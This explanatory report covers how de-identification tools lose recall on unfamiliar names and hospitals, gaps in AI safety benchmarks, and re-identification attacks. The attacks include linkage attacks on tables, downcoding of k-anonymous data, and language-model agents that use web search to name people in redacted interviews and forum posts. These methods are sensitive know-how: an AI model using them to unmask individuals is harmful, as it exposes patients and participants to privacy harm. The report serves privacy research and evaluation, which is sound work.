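Newer models have a related weakness with identifiers unlike those they were trained on. *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification* (Zambare, Aghakasiri et al., 2026) trained several language models on English discharge summaries with US-style identifiers. One small model, BERT, found 99% of such identifiers in new notes, but 75% to 83% when the researchers replaced them with identifiers typical of Mandarin, Spanish, Hindi, French or Bengali speakers. The much larger Llama 70B still found 95% to 97%, but it removed more harmless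 words.

Those figures cover addresses, phone numbers and other details as well as names, so they don't show how much of the loss came from names alone. Zambare and colleagues found little difference between masculine and feminine names, usually less than five points. They also nearly closed the gap between languages by training BERT on a mixture of languages, which brought recall to at least 98% for each of the five, even when that language was left out of the training data.

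Both studies used invented combinations of names, and a name is only a rough proxy for a person's background. Xiao and colleagues used just 20 first names and 20 surnames in each set. Zambare and colleagues relied on software that offers only a small pool of identifiers for some languages. Real notes would be better evidence, but they are hard to analyze by patient group. Palacios and colleagues did no such analysis because they had never extracted the details needed to define the groups, which were among the identifiers they were removing.

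### Moving to another hospital

Developers often test a tool on notes from the same source as its training data. In *A study of deep learning methods for de-identification of clinical notes*, Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2019) also tested a model on notes from a different source. They trained it on part of the i2b2 2014 collection, which comes from a Massachusetts hospital group. It found 94.0% of identifiers in the rest of that collection but only 82.7% in notes from the University of Florida, so its miss rate nearly tripled.

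The loss can be large even between a hospital and a nearby general practice. Hellemans and colleagues trained their best Dutch model at Antwerp University Hospital, where it had a recall of 98.9%. On 100 notes from a Belgian general practice, recall was 87.0%, and every other system they tested also did worse there. The SHIELD study by Posada and colleagues breaks the loss down by category, using a model trained on Stanford notes and then tested on i2b2:

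| Study | What the tool had to find | Recall on familiar notes | Recall elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | All identifiers | 94.0% | 82.7% |
| Hellemans and colleagues | All identifiers | 98.9% | 87.0% |
| Posada and colleagues | Doctors' names | 90% | 85% |
| Posada and colleagues | Patients' names | 88% | 79% |
| Posada and colleagues | Hospital names | 79% | 39% |

The studies used different rules for what counts as finding an identifier, so only figures in the same row are comparable. Some apparent losses may also come from differences in labeling. In the SHIELD study, every model had a recall near zero on ages in the i2b2 notes because the two collections define that category differently. Models do not always struggle to find hospital names in a new collection. One trained on radiology reports found 87% of them in the same i2b2 notes.

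Formatting seems to matter more than which names appear. When Hellemans and colleagues replaced the names in their test notes with others, recall did not fall significantly. Changing how patients' names were written lowered the hospital-trained model's recall by up to 19.2 points. No such change lowered the recall of a second model, trained only on synthetic notes, by more than 4.6 points. The second model's recall was 96.1% on the hospital notes, below the first model's, and 90.3% on the general practice notes, above the first model's, so a buyer who looked only at the hospital test would have picked the worse model for the general practice.

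In Oxford, the tool AnonCAT initially found only 23.6% of phone numbers because it did not recognise the hospitals' formats for internal extensions and pagers. After local adaptation, including training on 365 examples, it found 98.7%. But its recall on names fell from 98.1% to 78.5%, possibly because the new training had overwritten some of what the model had learned before. Kuo and colleagues found the loss only because they tested every category again.

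Performance can also vary within one hospital. Palacios and colleagues ran TiDE on 49 neurology notes from Texas Children's Hospital, and it found 97.6% of the identifiers, compared with 75.9% in the oncology notes. The neurology notes contained few local identifiers, and a different group had prepared them specifically for use with TiDE. In Oxford, GPT-4 had an F1 of 94.9% on general pathology reports and 67.2% on reports of bone and joint X-rays.

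Some tools work well on types of document they weren't trained on. Zambare and colleagues trained BERT on discharge summaries and tested it on referral letters, then did the reverse. Recall was 98% both times. However, the same software had generated the identifiers in both sets, so mainly the surrounding text differed. Even with this limited change, the model Qwen-7B found only 64% of identifiers in discharge summaries after training on referral letters, compared with 95% after training on discharge summaries.

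Comparing published scores is a poor way to estimate these losses. Aghakasiri and colleagues surveyed earlier work and found that studies use different data, different parts of the same data and different measures. They list GPT-4 as 99% accurate on the i2b2 notes in one study and 41% accurate in another, on what they describe as the same collection under a newer name. The 41% matches a formula that leaves out the harmless words the model correctly kept, so the two studies probably defined accuracy differently.

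A hospital can avoid much of this uncertainty by marking the identifiers in a sample of its own notes, and training the tool on the same sample may improve it. Yang and colleagues added dictionaries of names and places, some of them local, and trained their model further on 233 Florida notes. Its recall on Florida notes rose to 91.1%, about three points below the original i2b2 result.

### What AI safety benchmarks cover

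AI developers measure safety with benchmarks, which are usually fixed sets of test prompts with a rule for judging the answers. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 of them. It defines safety broadly, so it includes tests for bias and privacy as well as for dangerous requests.

| Feature of the benchmark | Number out of 210 | Share |
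|---|---|---|
| Uses fixed test data | 186 | 89% |
| Tests only predefined, known risks | 170 | 81% |
| Relies mainly or only on pass-fail rates | 166 | 79% |
| Tests isolated, single exchanges | 143 | 68% |
| States which risks it leaves out | 72 | 34% |
| Distinguishes levels of severity | 36 | 17% |
| Gives a principled reason for its severity levels | 14 | 7% |

A test of known risks might use jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) that researchers have already collected. A filter that blocks 99% of these may do much worse on a new one. The local codes in Houston are a close parallel, because they were missing from both the basic instructions and the original answers, so the score showed no problem.

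Of the other 40 benchmarks, 33 search for new forms of risks researchers already anticipate, for example by automatically rewriting prompts. Five cover problems that are well known elsewhere in machine learning but rarely appear in safety tests, such as worse performance on unfamiliar data. Only two look for entirely unforeseen behaviour.

Pass-fail rates have the same weakness as overall recall. If two filters each let through 20 of 1,000 harmful requests, they get the same score, even if one let through insults and the other instructions for making a weapon. Yu and colleagues cite HarmBench, which combines very different kinds of harm into a single rate of successful attacks. They also note that similar refusal rates can mean very different exposure to harm, depending on how common each kind of request is.

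Safety benchmarks can also have unreliable answers, because many use another language model to judge whether a response is harmful. Yu and colleagues used one in their demonstration benchmark on teenagers' mental health. The model's rating exactly matched an expert's on 77% of 30 sampled items. They disagreed mainly when the expert saw an implied meaning.

The review examines how researchers design tests, so it can't show that any particular filter is less safe than its score suggests. Fixed tests of known risks are useful because developers can compare models on the same prompts and check that an update hasn't reopened an old weakness. The review's percentages are approximate. Yu and colleagues classified the benchmarks by hand, stopped adding more once new ones revealed no new patterns, and describe the exact counts as indicative. But the imbalance towards known risks is too large for modest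 classification errors to change it. Only about a third of the benchmarks state which risks they leave out, so a buyer who sees a 99% safety score will often have to work out what the test did not cover.

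## How anonymised tables are re-identified

A de-identification tool could remove every identifier on its list, score 100% against an error-free answer key, and still leave patients identifiable from the remaining data. Researchers have studied this problem longest in tables, where each row describes a person and each column an attribute. Names and record numbers have their own columns, so a publisher can delete them without relying on software that might miss some. But other columns, such as birth date and postcode, may also appear in a second dataset that includes names.

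### The governor's hospital record

In 1997, Latanya Sweeney, a graduate student at MIT, learned that the Massachusetts Group Insurance Commission was sharing hospital data about state employees. The commission had removed names and addresses but kept each patient's birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code. Sweeney paid $20 for the Cambridge voter list, which gave the names of 54,805 voters along with the same three details. William Weld, the state's governor, lived in Cambridge. Only one voter and only one patient had his birth date, sex and ZIP code, so the hospital record was presumably his. Researchers call this a linkage attack because it joins two datasets through the details they share.

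Sweeney later described the arithmetic that prompted the test in *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know*. With 365 birthdays, two sexes and a lifespan of about 78 years, there are 56,940 possible combinations, but an average ZIP code has only about 25,000 residents. In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, Sweeney (2000) used summaries of the 1990 census to estimate that the combination of birth date, sex and ZIP code was probably unique for 87% of Americans. The share was 53% with town in place of ZIP code, and 18% with county.

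Sweeney's estimate that 87% of Americans are unique on ZIP code, sex and date of birth may be too high. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the estimate with the 2000 census and got 63%. The same method gave 61% for 1990, so changes in the population don't explain the difference. Golle couldn't confirm the cause without more details of Sweeney's method, but suspected the 1990 data, in which the ZIP code figures grouped ages into five-year bands. By either estimate, most Americans are unique on these three details. By Golle's figures, giving only the month and year of birth lowers the share to 4.2%, and giving only the year lowers it to 0.2%.

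### k-anonymity and three ways around it

Sweeney and another computer scientist, Pierangela Samarati, proposed a defence called k-anonymity in 1998. A table is k-anonymous if every row shares its quasi-identifiers with at least k − 1 other rows. The publisher achieves this by making values less precise or deleting them. An attacker who knows only a person's quasi-identifiers then has at most a one-in-k chance of picking the right row, and some regulators base their risk thresholds on that fraction. *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses* (Cohen, 2022) gives 5 as a common choice for k.

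In this invented example with k = 3, a hospital holds the exact ages and ZIP codes but publishes only the last three columns. An x marks a deleted digit.

| Exact age | Exact ZIP code | Published age | Published ZIP code | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 02138 | 30–39 | 0213x | HIV |
| 34 | 02139 | 30–39 | 0213x | HIV |
| 38 | 02139 | 30–39 | 0213x | HIV |
| 52 | 02141 | 50–59 | 0214x | Prostate cancer |
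| 55 | 02142 | 50–59 | 0214x | Depression |
| 58 | 02141 | 50–59 | 0214x | Prostate cancer |
| 71 | 02138 | 70–79 | 0213x | Epilepsy |
| 74 | 02139 | 70–79 | 0213x | Diabetes |
| 76 | 02138 | 70–79 | 0213x | Heart failure |

Every row matches two others on age and ZIP code, so the table meets its standard. Yet an employer who knows that a 34-year-old from 02139 went to this hospital learns that he has HIV. The employer can't tell which of the first three rows is the patient's, but all three have the same diagnosis.

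A colleague of the 55-year-old from 02142 also knows that she is a woman. The hospital left sex out of the table, but two of the three patients in her group have prostate cancer, so she must be the one with depression.

The 71-year-old has also been to a second hospital, which publishes its own 3-anonymous table with different age bands. Its group for ages 65 to 74 in 0213x contains one patient with epilepsy, one with asthma and one with a broken hip. A neighbour who knows he attends both hospitals for the same illness can conclude that he has epilepsy, the only diagnosis in both groups. Neither hospital could have found this problem by checking its own table.

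### Repairs and their limits

Researchers responded with stricter standards such as l-diversity, which in its simplest version requires each group to contain at least l different values in the sensitive column, here the diagnosis. With l = 2, the hospital could not publish the HIV group. But the prostate cancer group would pass, and the colleague would still learn about the depression. The two groups that reveal the epilepsy each contain three different diagnoses, so they would pass even with l = 3.

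Different values can also reveal much the same thing. A group whose members have three different cancers is 3-diverse, but it still reveals that all of them have cancer. If half of a group has HIV, compared with 1% of the whole table, an attacker has good reason to suspect that any given member has it, even though the group is 2-diverse.

The standard called t-closeness deals with that last case by requiring the mix of sensitive values in each group to be within a distance t of the mix in the whole table. A smaller t makes the table less useful. If t is zero, every group has the same mix of diagnoses, so a researcher could not learn from the table that heart failure is more common in older patients. A larger t keeps more of that pattern, but an attacker can use the same pattern to guess an individual's diagnosis.

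Both repairs also depend on the publisher correctly predicting which columns an attacker might know. Cohen showed that even treating every column as a quasi-identifier, as defenders of these methods might recommend, does not always protect the data. It also leaves no separate sensitive column, so l-diversity and t-closeness become the same as k-anonymity.

The attack, which Cohen calls downcoding, exploits the fact that a good anonymiser hides only as much data as it must. Suppose k is 2 and two rows are identical except that one patient is over 65 and the other is not. The anonymiser hides that value in both rows. If the two values had matched, it could have left them visible. A reader who knows that the anonymiser hides only what it must can therefore work out that one patient is over 65 and the other is not, and restore both original rows.

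Cohen proved that for some kinds of data, every program that works like this is vulnerable if it also generalises along a fixed hierarchy, such as city, state and country. In one construction, the attacker can recover every value in every row with a probability as close to 1 as desired. In another, based on more natural clustered data, the attacker almost always narrows down three-eighths of the values in a sizeable share of the rows. The attacker needs to know k, the hierarchy and the general statistical pattern of the data, but nothing about any individual.

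These proofs use data and hierarchies that Cohen designed for the purpose. Cohen did not try the attack on real anonymisation software, and knew of no free package that guarantees to hide as little as possible. The result rules out any claim that k-anonymity protects people regardless of the data, but it does not show how often real tables are vulnerable.

### The edX students

Cohen also examined a real release, in which Harvard and MIT published records of 476,532 students on their online learning platform, edX. Experts had anonymised the records with k = 5 to comply with US student privacy law. They defined 17 overlapping sets of quasi-identifiers and applied the standard to each set separately, rather than to all the quasi-identifiers together. Sixteen sets each covered a single course and included the student's gender, birth year, country and number of forum posts in that course. The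 last set was the list of courses a student had taken.

An attacker who knew all of these details could single out 33,925 students, or 7.1%. Some of those matches would be doubtful, because many students had never given their gender or birth year, and a row with blanks might be the target's instead. Allowing for this, Cohen counted 9,125 students (1.9%) who were unique beyond doubt in the published table. The number of forum posts in each course was alone enough to single out 120 students, and any classmate who had taken all 16 courses could have counted those posts.

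The release also failed its own standard because 245 students were unique by their list of courses alone. Cohen suspects that the publishers made the course lists 5-anonymous first, then broke up some of the groups by deleting rows while working on the other sets of attributes.

To test the danger in practice, Cohen paid about $120 for a month's access to a recruiter's account on LinkedIn, where people list the courses they have completed. Cohen searched for 135 students and found three, each of whom had failed to complete at least one course. Cohen was 90% to 95% confident in these matches but could not check them, because the university's ethics board did not allow contact with the students. The yield was low, especially as Cohen had picked students who were easy to distinguish. But the search cost little, and the cheapest recruiter account limits which profiles a user can see.

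### When any column can identify

Choosing quasi-identifiers is even harder when a table has thousands of columns. In 2006, the film rental company Netflix released about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a competition to improve its recommendations. It replaced their names with random numbers. Netflix told contestants that they probably couldn't reliably identify even their own ratings, partly because the release included only a small sample of its subscribers.

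Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) showed in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* that an attacker needs to know only a few films that the target has seen, with approximate ratings and dates. A program scores every record in the release by how well it fits this information, giving more weight to films that few people have rated. It accepts the best match only if its score is well above the second best. This rule guards against naming the wrong person when the target is not in the sample. When the researchers deleted the target's record and ran the program again, it usually found no match.

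Given eight of a subscriber's ratings, two of which could be completely wrong, and dates that could be off by two weeks, the program could single out 99% of the records. For 68% of records, two ratings with dates accurate to three days were enough. k-anonymity would have been little help, because most subscribers had nobody similar to them in the data. Putting them into groups of five would have required removing or generalising most of the ratings that the contestants needed.

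The 99% figure assumes that the attacker already has the eight ratings. To try to identify real subscribers, Narayanan and Shmatikov used film ratings that some had posted under their own names on the Internet Movie Database, a public website. *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011) lists the outcome as two matches among 50 users, neither verified. According to Sweeney, the demonstration still led to action by the US Federal Trade Commission and a lawsuit that Netflix settled.

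### Unique is not the same as identified

Reports often use "unique" and "re-identified" interchangeably, which makes the gap between 99% and two out of 50 easy to overlook. An attacker can in principle identify a person whose details are unique, but this requires a second source that links those details to a name, and both sources must be correct.

Schneier on Security's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013) describes how Sweeney's team used birth date, sex and ZIP code to try to name volunteers in the Personal Genome Project, a public research database. The team proposed names for 241 (42%) of the 579 volunteers who had given all three details. AboutMyInfo's *How unique am I?*, a web page from a project that Sweeney leads, puts the accuracy of those names at 84% to 97%, so the team correctly identified about 35% to 40% of the 579. That is still a large share, but it is far below the 63%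 or 87% of Americans whom the census estimates describe as unique.

Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, separated the two ideas mathematically. If p is the probability that a random person has a given combination of details, and n is the size of the population, the chance that someone with that combination is unique is

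(1 − p)^(n − 1)

and the chance that a match to that person is correct is

(1 − (1 − p)^n) / (np)

The chance of a correct match is always at least as high as the chance of uniqueness, because an attacker who finds two people with the same details can still guess right half the time. Rocher and colleagues estimated a 58% chance that Weld's birth date, sex and ZIP code were unique and a 77% chance that Sweeney's match was correct. If the hospital data had also shown that he had five children, the chance of a correct match would have been 99.8%.

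Rocher and colleagues' best-known finding is that 15 demographic attributes would correctly re-identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset. The figure comes from a narrower calculation, which uses a 5% sample of census records to estimate that 15 attributes would make 99.98% of people in Massachusetts unique. An attacker would still have to know all 15 accurately, but some commercial data is that detailed. They cite a de-identified file sold by the data broker Experian, with 248 attributes for each of 120 million households or individuals in the US.

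Their method also weakens the common defence that an attacker can never trust a match if the released data cover only part of the population. They trained their model on 1% of a set of US census records and used it to estimate which people were unique in the full set. When the model gave someone a probability above 95% of being unique, it was wrong about 5% of the time. An attacker could use these probabilities to pick out the matches worth trusting.

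### The dispute over real-world risk

Defenders of de-identification argue that successful attacks are rare and that most of the famous ones exploited improperly protected data. El Emam and colleagues searched for every published attack that had re-identified people and found 14. On average the attackers identified 26% of records, but the 95% confidence interval was 5% to 48%, and the high rates came from small databases. Twelve of the 14 attacks were on data that did not meet an existing standard, including the Massachusetts and Netflix data.

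Only one attack was on health data that met a standard, the US Safe Harbor rule. The US government had commissioned the attack as a test. *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* (Barth-Jones, 2012) reports that a team of statisticians tried to match about 15,000 hospital admission records of Hispanic patients to an expensive commercial database. The hospital system checked the proposed matches and found that two were correct, or 0.013% of the records.

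Barth-Jones also argues that the Massachusetts case was much weaker than its reputation. The voter list covered only about 55% of Cambridge's population, so someone missing from it could have shared Weld's details. The 2000 census counted 174 men aged 50 in Weld's ZIP code, from which Barth-Jones calculates only a 62% to 66% chance that no other man there shared his birth date. The match was convincing because Weld had collapsed in front of television cameras at a graduation ceremony in 1996, and newspapers had reported his hospital, tests and diagnosis. An attacker would rarely know so much about an ordinary patient.

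That calculation seems to understate the chance that the match was correct. It counts all the other men of Weld's age as possible matches, although the voter list had already ruled out those who were registered. Barth-Jones estimates that about 35% of the city's adults were not on the list, which would leave about 60 men and raise the chance to about 85%. The broader argument still holds, because an attacker who relies on an incomplete list will sometimes name the wrong person. Safe Harbor has also blocked this particular attack, since it would leave only a birth year and a three-digit ZIP code, which Weld would share with about 7,300 other men.

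The strongest reply is that the number of published attacks is a poor guide to how many are possible. Sweeney reports re-identifying children in an Illinois cancer registry, after which a court sealed the method. More than 20 academic publications rejected her work on Weld, and funders would not support such experiments without a promise of reassuring results. El Emam and colleagues acknowledge that unpublished attacks could move their average in either direction, and call the evidence insufficient to judge whether de-identification works. *Correction* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2015) discloses that El Emam had founded the de-identification company Privacy Analytics, and that he and his three colleagues did paid consulting on the subject.

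Sweeney also objects that the government's test only repeated the Massachusetts attack, on data that no longer contained the details it needed. A real attacker would look for another source of information, and Sweeney used newspapers. Washington State sold a file of all 648,384 hospital stays in the state in 2011, without names, for $50. Local newspapers had named people who were in hospital, often giving their age, home town and the cause, such as a motorcycle crash. Of 81 people in such stories, 35 (43%) matched exactly one record in the file. Ten of those records mentioned sensitive matters such as drug dependency or venereal disease, although most of the patients had been in road accidents.

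A journalist tried to reach 14 of the 35 matched people and spoke to eight, all of whom confirmed that the record was theirs. Sweeney's summary overstates this as verification of all the matches, but eight out of eight is good evidence that most were right. The method also didn't need an expert, as a temporary worker with no technical training took two working days to solve all five of the harder cases that Sweeney assigned.

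The Washington data did not meet the Safe Harbor standard, since they included five-digit ZIP codes, ages in months and the month of discharge. So this experiment does not contradict the defenders' main claim. A later one comes closer. Yoo, Thaler and colleagues, in *Risks to Patient Privacy*, used the same method in two other states and then reduced the data to what Safe Harbor allows:

| State | People in news stories | Unique matches in the state's data | Unique matches after Safe Harbor |
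|---|---|---|---|
| Maine | 244 | 69 (28%) | 8 (3%) |
| Vermont | 47 | 16 (34%) | 5 (11%) |

Safe Harbor prevented most of the matches, but the remaining rates are hundreds of times higher than the 0.013% in the government's test. Much of the difference arises because the government's figure is a share of all patients in a file, most of whom the attackers knew nothing about, while the figures for Maine and Vermont are shares of people whose hospital visit had already been in the news. The lower figure is more relevant to a patient chosen at random, and the higher ones to a patient whose employer or neighbour knows roughly when and why they went to hospital.

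Attacks have continued since the 2011 review. Rocher and colleagues cite a case in which the Australian health department released medical records for 10% of the population and researchers re-identified them within weeks. Sweeney found no reported privacy violation from any US state's hospital data, but most patients don't know these files exist and could hardly trace any harm back to them. The evidence for safety is better where users can't bring in outside data. Ford and colleagues found no published re-identification method that works under those conditions.

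### Differential privacy

Differential privacy avoids having to guess what an attacker knows. It is a property of the procedure that produces an output, and not of the output itself. The procedure must include some randomness. Call it M, and take any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data. M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

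Under differential privacy, one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, so a smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. The factor is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1, and 22,000 at ε = 10, which is hardly any guarantee. If an attacker starts out 50% sure that a certain person is in the data, seeing the output can make them at most about 52% sure at ε = 0.1 and 73% sure at ε = 1, no matter what else they know.

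A hospital could use this method to publish how many of its patients have HIV. Adding or removing one patient changes the count by at most one, so the hospital only needs to add random noise with a typical size of about 1.4/ε. With ε = 0.1, the published number will usually be within about 14 of the truth. An error of that size hardly matters if the true count is 12,000, but it makes a count of 12 useless. Differential privacy therefore hinders research into rare diseases and small groups the most.

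The guarantee also holds up better than k-anonymity when releases overlap. If two hospitals each publish statistics with ε = 0.5, the combined ε for a patient of both is at most 1. Each new statistic therefore weakens the protection, so a publisher must eventually stop answering questions, add more noise or accept a larger ε. Differential privacy also doesn't stop people from applying general findings to individuals. If a study shows that smoking causes lung cancer, an insurer can apply that to any smoker, including one who never took part.

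Like an accuracy percentage, ε means little without the unit it applies to. If the guarantee covers single notes, an ε of 1 per note could amount to 10 for a patient with ten notes.

Differential privacy suits counts, averages and other results that combine many people, but not the release of individual documents. Ordinary redaction software always turns the same note into the same redacted text, and a different patient's note would normally produce a different text. The two probabilities in the formula are then 1 and 0, so no value of ε can satisfy it. A hospital could add randomness, but at ε = 1 any other patient's note would have to be at least 37% as likely to produce the same text, so a researcher could not rely on that text to learn what happened to a particular patient.

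Cohen similarly points out that switching to differential privacy for tables means giving up rows that each correspond to a real person. A hospital can use a differentially private program to generate artificial notes from its whole collection, and these may be good enough for some purposes, such as testing software. Researchers who need the real notes still have to work with redacted ones, and language models can sometimes identify the patient from the remaining text.

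## How people are re-identified from redacted text

Even perfect redaction leaves the patient's diagnosis, job and hobbies in a note, along with the writer's style, all of which correlate with identity. *Paradox of De-identification* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a note with the birth date and ZIP code removed that still contains the words "pregnant and loves dressage". A reader can infer that the patient is a woman of childbearing age who probably lives in a wealthy area.

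Jiang and colleagues argue that no redaction tool can prevent re-identification and still keep the medical content that researchers need. People's illnesses depend partly on their age, sex and neighbourhood, so removing every clue to those would also remove that content.

### Predicting a patient's borough

To measure how much identifying information remains after redaction, Jiang and colleagues used UCSF's de-identification tool, Philter, to redact 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. They then trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which borough a patient lived in, and tested it on patients whose notes it had not seen.

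They report the results as AUC. For Brooklyn, for example, this is roughly the chance that the model gives a higher Brooklyn score to a random patient from there than to a random patient from elsewhere. Guessing gives 50, and perfect prediction gives 100.

| What the model could read | AUC for borough |
|---|---|
| Original note | 82.78 |
| Scrubbed note | 78.35 |
| Diagnosis only | 58.57 |

Scrubbing therefore lowered the model's score by only 4.43 points. Philter misses some identifiers, so part of the 78.35 may come from leftover place names. The hospital system also has three sites, and the model may have learned to tell them apart by how their staff write. The diagnosis-only result shows a real but weak signal, and it is better evidence about perfect redaction because a tool with 100% recall would still leave the diagnosis in place.

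The model inferred the patient's sex with more than 99.7% accuracy, but it did only slightly better than chance at inferring the month the note was written.

### From six guesses to one patient

Jiang and colleagues simulated a full re-identification attack, since knowing someone's borough is not enough to identify them. For each scrubbed note, the attacker predicts six details: the patient's sex and borough, the note's year and month, whether the patient's ZIP code has above-median income, and whether the insurance is public or private. The attacker then picks at random from the people on a patient list who match the predictions.

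The chance of success is the probability that the matching group contains the right patient, divided by the number of people in the group. If the group contains the patient 20% of the time and has 100 members, for example, the chance is 0.2%. The attacker can accept several likely months instead of one, which makes the group larger but more likely to include the patient. Jiang and colleagues tried every such setting, and the best gave a success rate of 0.34%. That is about 37 times the rate for an attacker who always guessed the most common value for each detail, which would be at most 0.0091%.

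The 0.34% is an average over the test patients at the best setting. The risk may be higher for the most exposed patients, such as someone with a rare disease and an unusual job.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the attacker has the complete patient list, including all six details. An insider or someone with a stolen hospital database might have such a list, but a voter list does not show a person's insurance or when a doctor wrote a note about them. The attacker also needs identified notes to train the model. But real attackers would not have to pick at random from the matching group. They could read the note and look for the patient's other details online, which is why Jiang and colleagues call their figure conservative.

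Six such broad details allow only 5,760 combinations, so even perfect predictions would have identified at most 3.4% of the patients if the list had contained all 170,283.

Jiang and colleagues calculate that at a 0.34% risk, about 170 people would be identified in a release the size of MIMIC-IV, which holds records on about 51,000 hospital patients. They also apply the rate to the 278 million Americans who live in urban areas and conclude that accepting it would expose "over 800,000 individuals". The multiplication gives about 945,000, but the larger problem is that the rate depends on the length of the list. If the list is ten times as long, each combination of the same six details matches about ten times as many people, so the success rate falls to about a tenth of what it was and the number of people identified stays about the same.

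If the New York list had contained all 170,283 patients, the attack would have identified about 580. A search of one national list would also identify only hundreds, unless the attacker could predict further details such as the patient's city. To reach 800,000, attackers would need every urban resident's notes, as well as a separate patient list and a separately trained model for each hospital system. The estimate of 170 has the same weakness, but the error is probably smaller because MIMIC-IV is much closer in size to the New York collection.

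### Interviews with scientists

BERT, a 2018 model, predicted only categories that the researchers had chosen in advance. Newer language models can pick out whatever is distinctive in a text and search the web for a person who fits.

In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, after removing some identifying details. The interviewer had asked the 125 scientists among them to describe a recent research project. Li (2026) found 24 scientists who mentioned published work, then used a language model with web search to look for the publications (*Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*). The search produced convincing matches for six of them. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50. Some of the matches were theses, which have a single author. A match to a paper with several authors shows only that the scientist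 is probably one of them.

Being named could harm some participants, who had criticised colleagues or admitted doubting their own technical skills. When Li reported the findings, Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Yet the script for the largest group, the general workforce, included the assurance that answers "won't be personally attributed to you".

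Two other teams tried to re-identify people from the same interviews. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) selected 33 scientists who had discussed their past research. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tried all 1,250 participants.

| Study | Interviews attacked | Judged identified | Basis for the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 | 6 (25%) | Checked by hand against the publication |
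| Lermen and colleagues | 33 | 9 (27%) | Checked by hand against the person's profile |
| Wen and Li | 1,250 | 43 (3.4%) | Same person named in at least three of four runs |

The first two percentages are shares of only those scientists chosen because they had talked about traceable work. As shares of all 125 scientists, they are 5% and 7%.

Nobody knows for certain that any of these matches is right, because none of the teams had a list of the participants' names. The model used by Lermen and colleagues proposed 11 names. They rejected two because the transcript contradicted the person's profile, and acknowledge that they cannot fully verify the other nine. The test used by Wen and Li is weaker in one respect, because a model could name the same wrong person every time.

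### Accounts with known owners

Lermen and colleagues got firmer evidence from 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers summarised each person's posts, removed names, web addresses and usernames, and gave the result to a language model that could search the web. They could check every answer against the LinkedIn profiles. The model correctly identified 226 of the 338 users (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times, so 90% of the names it gave were correct. It gave no name for most of the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

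These users were easier targets than most. Someone who links a forum account to a professional profile is not trying to hide and may write more freely about their work. The researchers also left in employers, universities and the names of people the user knew. Lermen and colleagues say that most pseudonymous accounts would be much harder to identify. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should worsen less than the 67%, because a cautious attacker can decline to answer when unsure. This is plausible, but the share of guesses that are correct also depends on how many targets can be found.

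In a second test, they started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. Every person had an account there, which made the task easier. The attacker could set a confidence threshold, and the researchers recorded how many people it found when 99% of its answers had to be correct:

| Method | Share of people found at 99% precision |
|---|---|
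| Adapted version of the Netflix attack | 0.1% |
| Search for accounts with similar content | 4.4% |
| The same search, with a language model comparing the candidates | 45.1% |

The first row may exaggerate the improvement, because the Netflix method was designed for film ratings but was used here on lists of employers, cities and programming languages. Lermen and colleagues also made a fairer comparison using discussions of films on the forum Reddit. They split each user's posts into two artificial accounts and tried to match them. At 99% precision, the Netflix method matched no users and the language model matched 2.8%.

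In the Reddit test, users who had written more were much easier to match. When the researchers required only 90% precision, the model matched 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both accounts, but 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. This suggests that a patient with a long history is much easier to identify from redacted notes than one with a single short visit, although none of these studies tested that.

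The attacks relied mainly on what people wrote about. Authorship researchers can also compare texts by sentence structure and use of common words, which redaction barely changes. Lermen and colleagues suggest that combining the two approaches is a promising research direction.

Language models identify people more reliably from some kinds of text than from others. Lermen and colleagues cite a study in which even the best models struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions, although they did well on Wikipedia articles. Success also varies by occupation. Wen and Li generated 822 artificial interviews from public information about real people, so they knew whom each one was based on. Averaged over 15 versions of the attack, the models confidently and correctly named 51% of the professors but only 6% of the actors. Professors have a public record of institutions and publications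 that points to one person, while many actors share the same film credits. Less is publicly known about most patients than about either group, so these percentages do not estimate the risk to patients.

### The same redaction against better attackers

A hospital wants to know whether anyone can identify its patients, and recall is only a proxy for that. Jiang and colleagues make the same objection to Safe Harbor's list of identifiers. As attackers' tools improve, the same recall score becomes a worse proxy.

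Wen and Li provide the clearest measurement of this. They took 143 of their artificial interviews and masked the remaining names, places and similar items with Presidio. They then gave the same masked text to different language models, all with web search:

| Attacking model | Identified before masking | Identified after masking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 42.0% | 26.6% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high reasoning effort | 84.6% | 68.5% |
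| GPT-5.6 Terra, highest reasoning effort | 95.1% | 79.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.2% | 85.3% |

Presidio's recall is the same in every row because the text is the same. GPT-4.1 Mini came out in April 2025 and GPT-5.6 Terra in July 2026. If a hospital had published this text, its recall score would not have changed between those dates, but the newer model would have identified three times as many people as the older one. The models differ in size as well as age, so the comparison overstates how fast any one kind of model is improving.

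The absolute rates are high partly because of how Wen and Li chose the interviews. At least one model had already identified each of the 143 people, and all of them had discussed their lives publicly on Reddit. The original text also contained few names, so Presidio changed only 0.42% of the characters. A combination of ordinary phrases, such as a role, a project and a period of time, usually identified the person.

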